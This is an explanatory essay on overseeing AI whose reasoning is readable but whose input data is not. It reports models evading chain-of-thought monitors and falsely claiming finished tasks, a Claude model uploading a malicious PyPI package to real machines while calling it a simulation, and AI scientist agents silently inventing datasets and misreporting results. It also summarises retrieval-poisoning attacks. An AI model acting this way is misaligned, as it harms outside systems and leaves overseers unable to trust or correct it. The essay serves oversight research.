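# Oversight when an AI's reasoning is readable but its input data is not

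## What an overseer can and cannot check in readable reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they give an answer. An overseer then decides whether to accept the answer. The overseer may be a doctor, a regulator, a company's review team, or a second AI model used for monitoring. Overseers can often read all of the reasoning without seeing the documents, records or measurements behind it. The conclusion may then be wrong even though the reasoning is faultless, because a record was false, a web page was out of date, or the system read the evidence for only one side.

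A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working toward an answer. According to *Thinking*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model restates the question in this text, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail.

All of the model's information about a particular task is in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any files, the results of searches and calculations, and the model's own output. Its size is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*.

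Input data is everything in the context window that the model did not write. A person may have supplied it, or a retrieval system may have fetched it. A retrieval system searches a collection and passes on the passages that best match the question. It often does this by turning each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selecting the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent searches, reads the results, decides what to search for next and stops when it has enough, so it chooses much of its own evidence.

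### Why overseers read the trace

Nearly all leading language models share a design called the transformer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when a transformer works through a long enough series of steps that depend on one another, it must write some of those steps down. The written reasoning therefore contains some of the information the model uses, though the paper acknowledges that a model could give words private meanings that nobody can decode.

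In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much the trace helps an overseer. They varied how much monitoring models could see of another model's work and asked them to predict something about its behavior, such as whether it had cheated on a coding test. Monitors that saw only the actions, tool results and final answers were mediocre at this. Monitors that saw only the trace did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best.

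A monitor that has access only to a model's reasoning trace is one of the clearest cases of an overseer with readable reasoning and no data. Its good results came from tests of whether the model followed a planted hint or sabotaged code. The tests did not cover whether the documents the model had read were true. Even a monitor that is shown every message has access only to what a tool returned, which may be false.

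Monitors can miss harmful behavior even when they can read a model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, warns that reading traces fails to catch harms that need no complex reasoning. Guan and colleagues found such harms in tasks where a needed image was missing or every tool call failed. A model needs little reasoning to claim falsely that it finished such a task, and some of these claims left nothing in the trace for a monitor to find. The trend is also discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, found the model less monitorable than its predecessor. It was more able to control its own trace and less likely to put incriminating material in it. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, but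 the company still took it as a reason to develop audits that examine more than the trace.

### Valid reasoning from a false record

Checking a trace mostly means checking an argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true.

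Suppose a hospital's AI system calculates a child's dose of a medicine. The rule is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the recorded weight is 82 kilograms, so the system recommends 820 milligrams. The argument is valid, but a clerk swapped two digits in the weight. The child weighs 28 kilograms, so the right dose is 280 milligrams.

An overseer can confirm the multiplication from the trace alone and would notice a step that did not follow. Sometimes the trace also contains enough information to reveal bad data. If this one mentions that the patient is seven years old, a careful reader should question a weight of 82 kilograms. Without such a conflict, the overseer cannot tell from the trace that the 82 should be 28, and needs the original chart or someone who has seen the child.

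Well-formed reasoning is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *RAudit* (2026) describes a protocol in which one language model audits another's reasoning without access to the correct answer. On 51 problems about cause and effect, no version of the protocol helped any of the models. They named their variables and argued coherently but kept the same biased, incorrect conclusions.

### Legibility, auditability and faithfulness

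Legibility is how well an overseer can read and follow the reasoning trace, while auditability is how well the overseer can check the input data against its source. A system can be highly legible but not auditable at all, or the reverse.

Reasoning is rarely either fully readable or fully hidden. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an observer may see in four tiers: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a version that the provider has summarised or filtered, and the explanation in the user's interface. A summary can omit the original's hedging and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Many overseers see nothing more detailed than a summary. When Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) set out to score the moral reasoning of nine models in *Measuring AI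 Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning as encrypted text, which they could not score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries. According to Anthropic's guide to thinking, a different model writes Claude's summaries, and no setting returns the raw trace. By contrast, Guan and colleagues list Kimi K2 Thinking among the models that give developers the full trace.

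| | Data the overseer can check | Data the overseer cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Legible reasoning | Kimi K2 Thinking shows its full trace while it applies a published tax rule. The overseer opens the rule and compares. | Kimi K2 Thinking shows its full trace while it works out a dose from hospital records that the overseer may not open. |
| Illegible reasoning | GPT-5.4, with its reasoning encrypted, totals a spreadsheet that the overseer also holds. | GPT-5.4, with its reasoning encrypted, ranks job applicants from files that the employer keeps private. |

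An overseer who can see a spreadsheet but not the model's reasoning about it can still check a total by adding up the column again. It is arguably more dangerous when a model calculates a dose from records the overseer cannot see, because the full, orderly reasoning invites trust even though the overseer cannot check the numbers it used.

Faithfulness concerns the link between the trace and the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a clear example of an unfaithful trace. A model answers a programming task with a lookup table built from the visible test inputs, but its trace makes generic remarks about edge cases and never mentions the tests. This trace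 would mislead even an overseer who could read every input, including the tests.

The dosing system has the opposite fault. Its trace may accurately report that it read 82, multiplied by 10 and answered 820. Even if researchers examined the model's internals and confirmed this computation, the child would still get nearly three times the right dose. More faithful traces cannot fix this, because the error was in the record before the model read it.

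An overseer can still miss errors when the data is auditable. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the program code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. All three accepted one analysis that blamed a security flaw on a mechanism that cannot occur.

### Why the data stays out of reach

The most ordinary obstacle is volume. A single request to the larger Claude models can include 600 images or PDF pages, and a person would need about forty hours to read text as long as three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Agents process far more than one context window holds, and they discard material as they work. Anthropic's engineers describe subagents, helper models that a lead agent sends out on part of a task, which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. They also recommend clearing old tool results from the window to save space. When the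 lead agent answers, the original documents may therefore be out of view for both it and the overseer. There are also many reasoning traces to check. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. This volume is one reason the overseer is so often another model.

An overseer may have time to read the data but no right to because it is confidential, as with medical files, trade secrets and sealed court papers. Sampling makes a large volume of records manageable, but it doesn't help an overseer who isn't allowed to open any of them.

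Some input data is no longer available when an overseer tries to check it. A news page, a share price or a stock level in a warehouse database can change after the model reads it, and a sensor reading is lost unless somebody stored it. Other data survives in a form that people cannot read, such as an embedding or the raw signal from a scanner. Sometimes the provider of the AI system encrypts the data.

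### What a developer sees of a web search

Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes what a developer receives when Claude searches the web through the company's API. In its example, the model looks up Claude Shannon's birth date. The developer receives the search query and, for each result, the page's address, its title, the date the site was last updated and the page content. The content is encrypted, so the developer cannot read it. Anthropic's servers decrypt it when the developer sends it back in a later request, and they reject the request if the content has been changed.

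In Anthropic's example, the model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. Each citation includes an excerpt of up to 150 characters. The excerpt here contains the dates of Shannon's life and breaks off partway through a list of professions, so the readable evidence supports the birth date but not the birthplace. To check the birthplace, the developer has to open Wikipedia, where the current article may differ from the text the model read.

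In basic search, every result enters the model's context window. From version 20260209 onwards, Claude can write and run code that filters the results first, so that only what the code keeps reaches the window. This saves tokens, but it also means the model may not have read every page in the list of results. By default, the response still includes the search results along with the code's result blocks. From version 20260318, a developer can set `response_inclusion` to "excluded", which drops those search results from the response once the code has used them.

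The developer controls this, and can also make the model call the search directly, without filtering, so that the interface always returns the full results. But the overseer is often someone else, such as a client or regulator who receives the finished answer and depends on settings the developer chose, perhaps only to keep responses short. The newest Claude models also return no thinking text unless the developer asks for the summary.

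### Ten studies of a drug

Suppose that an AI system reviews the evidence on a drug. Ten studies exist, and each has a score between −1, strong evidence against the drug, and +1, strong evidence in its favour. Six studies score −0.5 and four score +0.5. The average over all ten is

(6 × −0.5 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.1,

so the evidence as a whole leans slightly against the drug. The system opens three studies, all of them favourable, and reports +0.5.

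The scoring follows *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that search for documents and write cited reports. The paper calls the full set of documents, fixed before the audit, the candidate pool. Evidence selection bias is the gap between the conclusion supported by the documents an agent read and the one supported by the whole pool. Here it is 0.6 on a scale with a range of only 2. The paper stresses that a pool average describes only the pool, so the average of −0.1 is not the truth about the drug. The paper's equal weighting of documents is also a convention.

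The trace of this review names three studies, describes each correctly and cites them all. It contains no false premise like the child's weight, so the test of soundness does not catch the fault. The argument is inductive in the sense given in Stanford's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, meaning that its premises are meant to give some grounds for the conclusion but not to guarantee it. A better test for such arguments is the set of criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier that Henselmans and colleagues use for their scoring. These require the premises to be acceptable, relevant and together sufficient. The three favourable studies are acceptable and relevant evidence, but they are insufficient because there are seven other studies that the trace never mentions.

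An overseer with the list of all ten studies would have grounds for suspicion. Only 4 of the 120 ways to pick three studies from the ten give three favourable ones, so a random draw would produce this result about 3 percent of the time. An overseer with only the report cannot calculate this. The lopsided choice need not be deliberate, since one early favourable result can steer the next query towards other favourable results. Xiao and colleagues offer a way to correct the average, given a log of how the search chose its documents.

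### Hashes and signatures

Much of the work on checking data relies on two tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. In a hash commitment, a laboratory publishes the hash of a document but keeps the document private. When the laboratory later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that it is the same document. Short or guessable data needs a random string added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash every possibility until one matched. For a child's weight in whole kilograms, that would take at most a hundred or so guesses.

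A digital signature links data to its signer. The signer signs a message with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Anthropic's interface uses signatures to verify that the thinking blocks a developer sends back are authentic.

A hospital could hash and sign the record that gives the child's weight as 82 kilograms, and both checks would pass whether or not the weight was correct. In the drug review, hashes of the three studies that the system opened could show that nobody had altered them since, but the overseer still couldn't see the other seven. If hashes of all ten were published before the search began, the overseer could at least confirm which list the three came from.

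## How false, outdated or one-sided data enters sound reasoning

The child's weight went wrong when a clerk typed it, and the drug review went wrong much later, when the system chose which studies to open. Errors can also arise in between, when someone collects data from a source, a database stores it, a search retrieves it, or a filter selects what enters the model's context window. An error from any of these steps can become a premise that the model then reasons from correctly.

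### From the scale to the context window

The weight may be wrong before anyone records it, because the hospital's scale is out of adjustment or a parent guessed. People also make mistakes when recording data, such as the swapped digits. Databases have gaps too, because they hold only what somebody thought to record.

Stored data gets old. A child's weight of 28 kilograms that was right in January is probably too low by the next winter, and a reader can't tell from the number alone when someone measured it. Values can also get separated from their descriptions, such as their units. 28 kilograms is about 62 pounds, so a table that loses its units can turn a correct measurement in pounds into 62 kilograms.

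A search can fetch the wrong record, such as the chart of another patient with the same name, or an outdated version of the right one. Last year's dosing guideline and this year's may differ in a single number, so their embeddings are nearly identical and a search by meaning can't reliably rank the current one first. Filtering then removes material before the model reads it. Code that keeps only lines containing the word "weight" would discard a nurse's note that the scale was broken.

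Information can be lost even after it enters the context window. When a long task fills the window, many agents replace older material with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary keeps "82 kilograms" but drops "from the intake form, not yet confirmed", the model no longer sees that the number is unconfirmed.

### Six kinds of bad input

| Kind | Example | Possible sign in the reasoning trace |
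|---|---|---|
| Fabricated: it describes something that never existed or happened | A drug trial that nobody ran | None, unless the model looks for the trial elsewhere and notes that it found nothing |
| Altered: it differs from the original, through tampering or error | 28 kilograms becomes 82 | A conflict with another input, such as the patient's age |
| Outdated: it was true once | Last year's weight | An old date, if the model copies the date into its reasoning |
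| Planted: an outsider put it where the system would find it, to change the answer | A web page written to promote the drug | Perhaps an unfamiliar source; otherwise none |
| Mislabelled: the content is right but its description is wrong | Pounds marked as kilograms, or another patient's chart | An implausible result |
| True but selected: every item is accurate, but together they mislead | Three favourable studies out of ten | Sometimes a run of one-sided search queries |

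These kinds overlap. "Planted" describes how an item arrived and the other terms describe what is wrong with it, so a planted study is usually fabricated as well. A label that was accurate when written can become wrong over time.

Most of the signs in the table appear only if the bad input conflicts with something else the model read, as a weight of 82 kilograms would with an age of seven, and the model mentions the conflict. Selectively chosen evidence may not conflict with anything, so detecting it requires statistics on the whole pool it was chosen from. AI scientist systems, which run experiments as well as read about them, can also be selective by choosing among datasets or results without disclosing the choice.

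### Planted documents that never reach the model

Researchers have often tested planted documents on a simplified retrieval system, which compares whole documents with the question and passes the best matches directly to the model. Working systems usually split each document into short passages, called chunks, before searching, then use a second model, the re-ranker, to read each candidate passage alongside the question and reorder the list. Only the top few passages enter the context window.

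Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared the two designs using three existing attacks, three public sets of questions and six language models. They counted an attack as a success when the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The attacks succeeded on 84 to 96 percent of the targeted questions in the simplified system, and on 12 to 37 percent with chunking and re-ranking. Splitting a planted document scatters its message over several passages. When passages were only 128 characters long, the best one typically matched the question about a third as well as the whole document had. Re-rankers tend to drop such fragments.

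This protection is a side effect, because a re-ranker is designed to estimate whether a passage answers the question, and a false passage can answer it. Planted documents that Nie and colleagues adapted to the full pipeline succeeded at least 88 percent of the time. Four published defences lowered their success rate only to between 65 and 86 percent.

### One misleading document in a research report

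A deep research agent plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what such agents do when one of their sources is false. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and assigned each a specific false conclusion, which they checked by hand against authoritative sources. They produced 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions and added these documents only to the private pools that the agents searched, to avoid polluting the web.

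Two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each ran with three language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports failed without a misleading document in the pool. With one, an average of 54.7 percent failed. Adding more misleading documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0 percent with three and 58.3 percent with five.

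Timing made a much larger difference. When the false material entered before the research began, 40.5 percent of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 44.2 percent when it entered partway through and 85.5 percent when it arrived just before the agent wrote its final synthesis. An agent that still has searching to do may find something that contradicts the document or displaces it. A document's position in the search results barely mattered, but reports adopted 61.0 percent of the conclusions from documents that looked like academic papers and 37.5 percent of those from social media posts.

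A model could recognise one of these documents as misleading when its only task was to check it, and still accept the document's conclusion during a research task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access all classed it as misleading, and those five included the three that ran the agents. In some WebThinker runs that the researchers inspected, false evidence from an early search reappeared when the agent was writing.

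Google's Gemini Deep Research had the same weakness. It received the documents as files while its web search stayed on, and it adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three. The rate fell to 8 percent when the three documents came from low-authority institutions.

Zhu and colleagues also tested two defences on DeerFlow, which had failed in 60 to 76 percent of reports without them. Prompting the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until corroborated cut the failure rate to between 37 and 57 percent, depending on the model. Adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim cut it to between 20 and 58 percent. With both defences, the rate ranged from 15 to 62 percent, and for one model the combination was worse than either defence alone. This is probably because the checking agent searched the same pool, which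 included the misleading documents, and could treat a false document as evidence for its own claims.

The 54.7 percent doesn't estimate how many real research reports are wrong, because that also depends on how often agents meet false documents that fit their question this closely, which the experiment didn't measure. The experiment scored finished reports, so its rates don't show how often the agents expressed doubts in their traces.

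### Writing up a claim that the user supplied

The prompt is also input data, and it can contain a false premise. *PseudoBench* (2026) is a set of 200 pseudoscientific claims, each with its supposed evidence, taken from Wikipedia's coverage of pseudoscience and a Chinese forum for fringe theories. One task is to invent a perpetual motion machine. The set excludes live scientific disputes and keeps claims that are unfalsifiable or contradict well-established science. Seven agent systems received the claims one at a time and were told to carry out a research project supporting each one and write it up as a paper.

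A judge model scored every paper from 0 to 100 on its quality, how closely it kept to the claim and its evidence, and how persuasive it was. The benchmark averages these into a hazard score and defines resistance as 100 minus that score. Resistance ranged from 15.4 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 to 27.4 for OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. No system refused outright more than 4 percent of the time. Average times ranged from three and a half to fourteen minutes per paper.

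These scores make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. A third of the hazard score is for presentation, so a well-written paper that refuted the claim would still count as partly hazardous. If it scored 90 for quality and zero for the rest, its resistance would be only 70. The agents were also prompted to support the claim, so they were partly following instructions.

*PseudoBench* tests that second point. With a neutral prompt, the share of papers in which OpenAI's Codex rejected the claim or removed most of its substance rose from 7.0 to 48.5 percent, and average persuasiveness fell from 74.2 to 19.7. *PseudoBench* describes the other 51.5 percent as supporting pseudoscience. That count is loose because it includes every paper that scored above the minimum for preserving the claim, and some of those had presumably weakened it. Still, Codex did not reliably reject premises that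 a physics student should question, even with a neutral prompt.

The subject of the claim also mattered. On a 100-point scale for how fully the papers preserved the original claim, papers on mathematics and mysticism scored 73.5 to 74.9, while those on physics, engineering and earth science scored 85.8 to 87.1. The benchmark's creators suggest that an agent can check a mathematical claim by calculating, whereas a false claim in physics comes with familiar formulas and no quick way to refute it. If they are right, the agents did better where reasoning alone could expose the error than where they needed a measurement.

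The judge also suspected that some of the papers' external citations were invented, ranging from 3.9 percent for Codex to 18.0 percent for EvoScientist. If another agent later retrieves one of these papers, any invented citations become part of its input data.

### A real network described as a simulation

Sometimes the people running a system supply the false premise by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had first reported three of the incidents in July, after finding them in a review of 141,006 test runs.

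Some of the reasoning that followed was a natural inference from the bad premise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. That would have been a reasonable conclusion on a sealed network. Anthropic still judged the attack reckless because the model almost never questioned the assumption.

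Claude Mythos 5 had far more evidence against the premise. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its trace, it mostly described this as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without context, to separate instances of the same model, which judged that 79 percent came from real systems. In the original trace, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of its actions.

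The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided on the upload, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. The rate later fell to almost zero, then jumped to about 40 percent when a compaction replaced much of the context. The model's earlier writing seems to have influenced how it interpreted new evidence.

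The false premise explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers reran it from just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the network was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It took actions outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. In July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have inferred so much about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

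Unlike the mistyped weight, this error left signs in the trace. Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", then decided in the next step that it was probably in a simulation after all. A careful reader could have questioned that reversal. But when Anthropic tested a new set of automated monitors that read the chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness, they missed this incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such actions. The operators could also have settled the question without reading any reasoning, by testing whether the machine could reach the internet.

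### An old label on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that uses software from Palantir.

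The bad input seems to have been an outdated label. Just Security reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had classed the school building as a legitimate military target because it was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. That label was about a decade out of date when the war began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show a wall between the school and the base since 2015 and separate entrances soon after. A play area is also visible on Google Earth.

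Better information was also available inside the military. The Decoder reported that US forces missed a note identifying the site as a school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts. If these accounts are right, the failure lay in how the military stored and retrieved the data and how people responded to the warnings.

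International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that names three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system. But former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed. Both accounts could be true if people relied too heavily on software that worked as designed but contained a wrong label.

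The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, and no reasoning trace is public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an AI model reasoned about the school, or whether its inputs included the note or any warning.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each one. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check might have revealed the play area.

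## What reviewers miss when they see the argument but not the data

An analyst can check a target record against a public map because the map is available. Reviewers of AI work often have nothing similar to check against. Similarly, a journal referee usually judges the argument in a finished paper without knowing which data the author changed or left out. Several studies offer evidence on how much more reviewers catch when they also receive the material behind the argument.

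### Research papers on invented data

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system takes a research question, plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and produces a paper.

The researchers invented a problem so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, such as a red triangle followed by a blue circle, and a hidden rule sorts the strings into "accept" and "reject". One rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to build a program that learns to predict the label. They received the data split, as is usual in machine learning, into a training set to learn from, a validation set for comparing versions of the program, and a test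 set that researchers should use only once, for the final score.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues looked for cheating with the test set by flipping 20 or 30 percent of its labels at random. Nobody can predict a random flip, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80 or 70 percent. A much higher score would suggest that the program had trained on the test set.

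The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 percent in four of its 20 runs. When the researchers read the code and logs, they found that the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or a dataset it made up. They found no peeking. The system also replaced the data in a fifth run, where it scored 80.3 percent, just above the limit. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs. In one, it invented a dataset and scored 66 percent, below the limit of 70, so the score did not look suspicious.

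Neither of those two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the switch, and the papers from The AI Scientist v2 sometimes also left it out. According to Agent Laboratory's logs, the reason was that other data would make training or prototyping faster. Jones (2026), in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则*, the Chinese translation of a *Science* report, gives another cause. Data sometimes went missing when one part of a system handed work to another, and the system made up a replacement.

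A referee with only the papers would have found a method, a score and a comparison with the best previous result. A score of 66 percent would not make a careful referee suspicious, as a perfect score might.

Other research agents behave similarly. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, 2026) describes agents that silently shrink datasets, cut training short or replace a failed component with a lookup function. The code still runs, so a reviewer who only checks that it runs would miss these changes. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* that a team from Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

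### Picking the winner by its test score

AI scientist systems also use an automatic scoring step to choose which of their own experiments to pursue and report. Luo and colleagues tested whether this step relied on the test set. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. A scoring step that did not use the test results would have made the same choices as before.

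The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom candidate in 200 control trials. In 200 trials with reversed results, it chose that candidate 49 percent of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent.

Suppose five programs each guess at random on 100 test strings. Each gets 50 right on average, but the best of the five will typically get about 56. A paper that reports only the best program can describe it accurately and give its true score, and readers will still think the program learned something. The evidence is real, but someone chose which part of it to report, as with the three favourable studies of the drug.

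The systems were also poor at choosing datasets. Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and asked the systems to choose four. When the prompt listed the best known score for each dataset, 47.1 percent of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0 percent when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in about four-fifths of the runs in which it made a choice. A referee cannot notice either pattern from a paper that names four datasets.

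### What an auditor gained from logs and code

Luo and colleagues next asked an automated auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find such flaws. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They gave the auditor either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code. Both prompts described the task and gave rules for spotting the flaw.

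| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Jones gives a higher figure of about 80 percent for an auditor with the full logs. That figure may come from a revised version of the study, since Jones cites one dated December 20, 2025, or it may be for data leakage alone.

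Even with logs and code, the auditor caught only 78.3 percent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30.0 percent of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a flaw, an auditor with these rates would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. With the papers alone, it would flag 47 flawed papers and about 399 sound ones, which is hardly better than flagging papers at random.

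It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from data. The researchers gave the auditor the logs and the code together, but never the datasets, and the logs contain the system's plans and explanations as well as its results. An auditor that read Agent Laboratory's remark about faster prototyping could have caught the invented dataset from the reasoning alone. To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the data, the researchers would need to test one auditor that gets the paper with only the reasoning and another that gets the paper with only the results and data files.

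Some of the flaws were probably also easier to find than they would be in practice. Neither system had leaked test data on its own, so the researchers planted that flaw by editing the code and changing the logs to match. Access helped most with this flaw. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in a log, and much depends on whether a log includes discarded attempts.

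Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the logs. It would be less likely to get much from the paper alone, because even an expert couldn't find four failed attempts if the paper left them out.

Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told Jones he agreed, and said that such tools already carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. But Jones notes that the full logs are far too long for a human referee to read. In practice, another model would do much of this oversight, with error rates like the ones above.

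### Spreadsheets behind clinical trials

Referees of clinical trials have a similar problem. A manuscript usually gives averages for each group of patients but not the individual measurements, so referees can miss errors that the averages hide. If a clerk recorded one child in a group of 50 as 82 kilograms instead of 28, the group's average weight would rise by only about one kilogram.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), he reported finding false data in 67 of the 153 trials with patient spreadsheets (44 percent), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without them (2 percent). The warning signs included duplicated rows and columns of numbers, which can't be seen in a table of averages.

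The more than twentyfold difference between these figures presumably reflects, in part, how the journal chose which spreadsheets to request. Suspicion about a manuscript was one reason for a request, and in the later part of the period the authors' country was another. If the requests picked out nearly all the trials with false data, the other 373 may have contained only about six. If the requests had nothing to do with quality, about 163 of those 373 contained false data and Carlisle missed all but six. The true number is presumably between these two.

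Carlisle also used his own judgment to decide which data were "false", and a reviewer with thousands of extra numbers has more chances to find something that looks wrong, including by coincidence. A better test would have reviewers judge each manuscript first without its spreadsheet and then with it, and include some trials with data that the researchers knew to be good. Still, a reviewer can only notice copied rows by looking at the rows, so at least part of the gap must come from access to the data.

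### A jury with the code and the answer key

The jury experiment by Li and colleagues tested reviewers who had almost all the information they could want. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B, received pieces of program code as input data. They had to decide whether each piece contained a security vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it.

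The jurors were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. Each received the code, the model's reasoning trace, its final answer and a reference answer. They voted on the three points, and a fixed rule turned the votes into a label of correct, partly correct or incorrect. A member of the research team who knew security analysis labelled the same work without seeing the jury's verdicts. The labels compare as follows across the three models.

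| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partly correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partly correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury gave its harshest label, "incorrect", to only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. It gave the same label to 18 analyses that the human considered correct, and these made up most of the analyses it marked incorrect. The jury matched the human label on 87 of 171 analyses, while an overseer who ignored the evidence and called every analysis correct would have matched it on 102.

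Li and colleagues deliberately overrepresented cases that the jury tended to get wrong, so these rates aren't estimates of how it would do on ordinary code. The verdicts still had some use. An overseer who sent an expert every analysis the jury didn't judge "correct" would have caught 31 of the 34 incorrect analyses, but would also have sent 44 of the 102 correct ones.

Stricter instructions didn't fix the problem. When Li and colleagues required the jurors to quote code as evidence for each condition of a vulnerability, the jury labelled almost nothing correct. A jury with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was somewhat better at separating correct analyses from the rest, but its three-way labels were still no better than calling everything correct. Google's model also failed to return a usable vote in most cases.

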